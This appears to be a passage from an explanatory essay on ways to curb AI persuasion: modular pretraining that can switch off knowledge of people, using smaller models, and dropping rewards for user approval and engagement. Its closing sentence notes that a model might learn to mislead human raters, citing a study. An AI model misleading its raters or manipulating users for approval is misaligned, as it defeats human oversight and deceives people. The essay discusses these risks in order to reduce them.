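A developer could instead put knowledge of people in a part of the network that can be turned off. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) does this with knowledge of the Harry Potter books. Given an opening based on the first line of the first book, the model normally mentions Hogwarts and other details from the story. With that part off, it still writes coherently but doesn't refer to Harry Potter, and its loss on the books matches that of a model never trained on them.

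*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a method for controlling which parameters learn from which data, so that developers can later remove a subject by removing a module. Its results come close to those of filtering the training data, but it needs only one training run instead of a new run for each combination of subjects. A company could use it to offer a chemistry assistant without the module on people and a tutor with it.

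However, knowledge of people is harder to separate from other text than the Harry Potter books are. If nearly every document contains information about people, much of that knowledge will probably end up in the modular network's core, which always stays on.

### Smaller models, or no training on reactions

Using smaller models would be simple but wasteful. In Hackenburg's conversation experiments, Qwen1.5-7B had more than 60 per cent of Llama3-405B's persuasive effect with about a two-hundredth of the training compute. Developers would also give up much of the larger model's ability in science, programming and other areas. A limit on size would be easy to get around too, because a reward model could make up for the smaller size.

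If developers didn't train a model on people's reactions, they would leave its knowledge of people intact but remove a direct reward for using that knowledge to please or change them. They would not need a new kind of network or a smaller training set. The drawback would be largely commercial, since a company that gave up reward models like Kuaishou's could lose users to a competitor that kept them.

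Developers also use people's judgements to teach chatbots to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, so abandoning all human feedback would remove much of the oversight that Shah wants to keep. As a compromise, developers could stop rewarding models for approval and engagement, and have raters check answers for accuracy instead. Where a computer can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof, no rater is needed. For other answers, a model might still learn to mislead the raters, as in the study by Wen and others.
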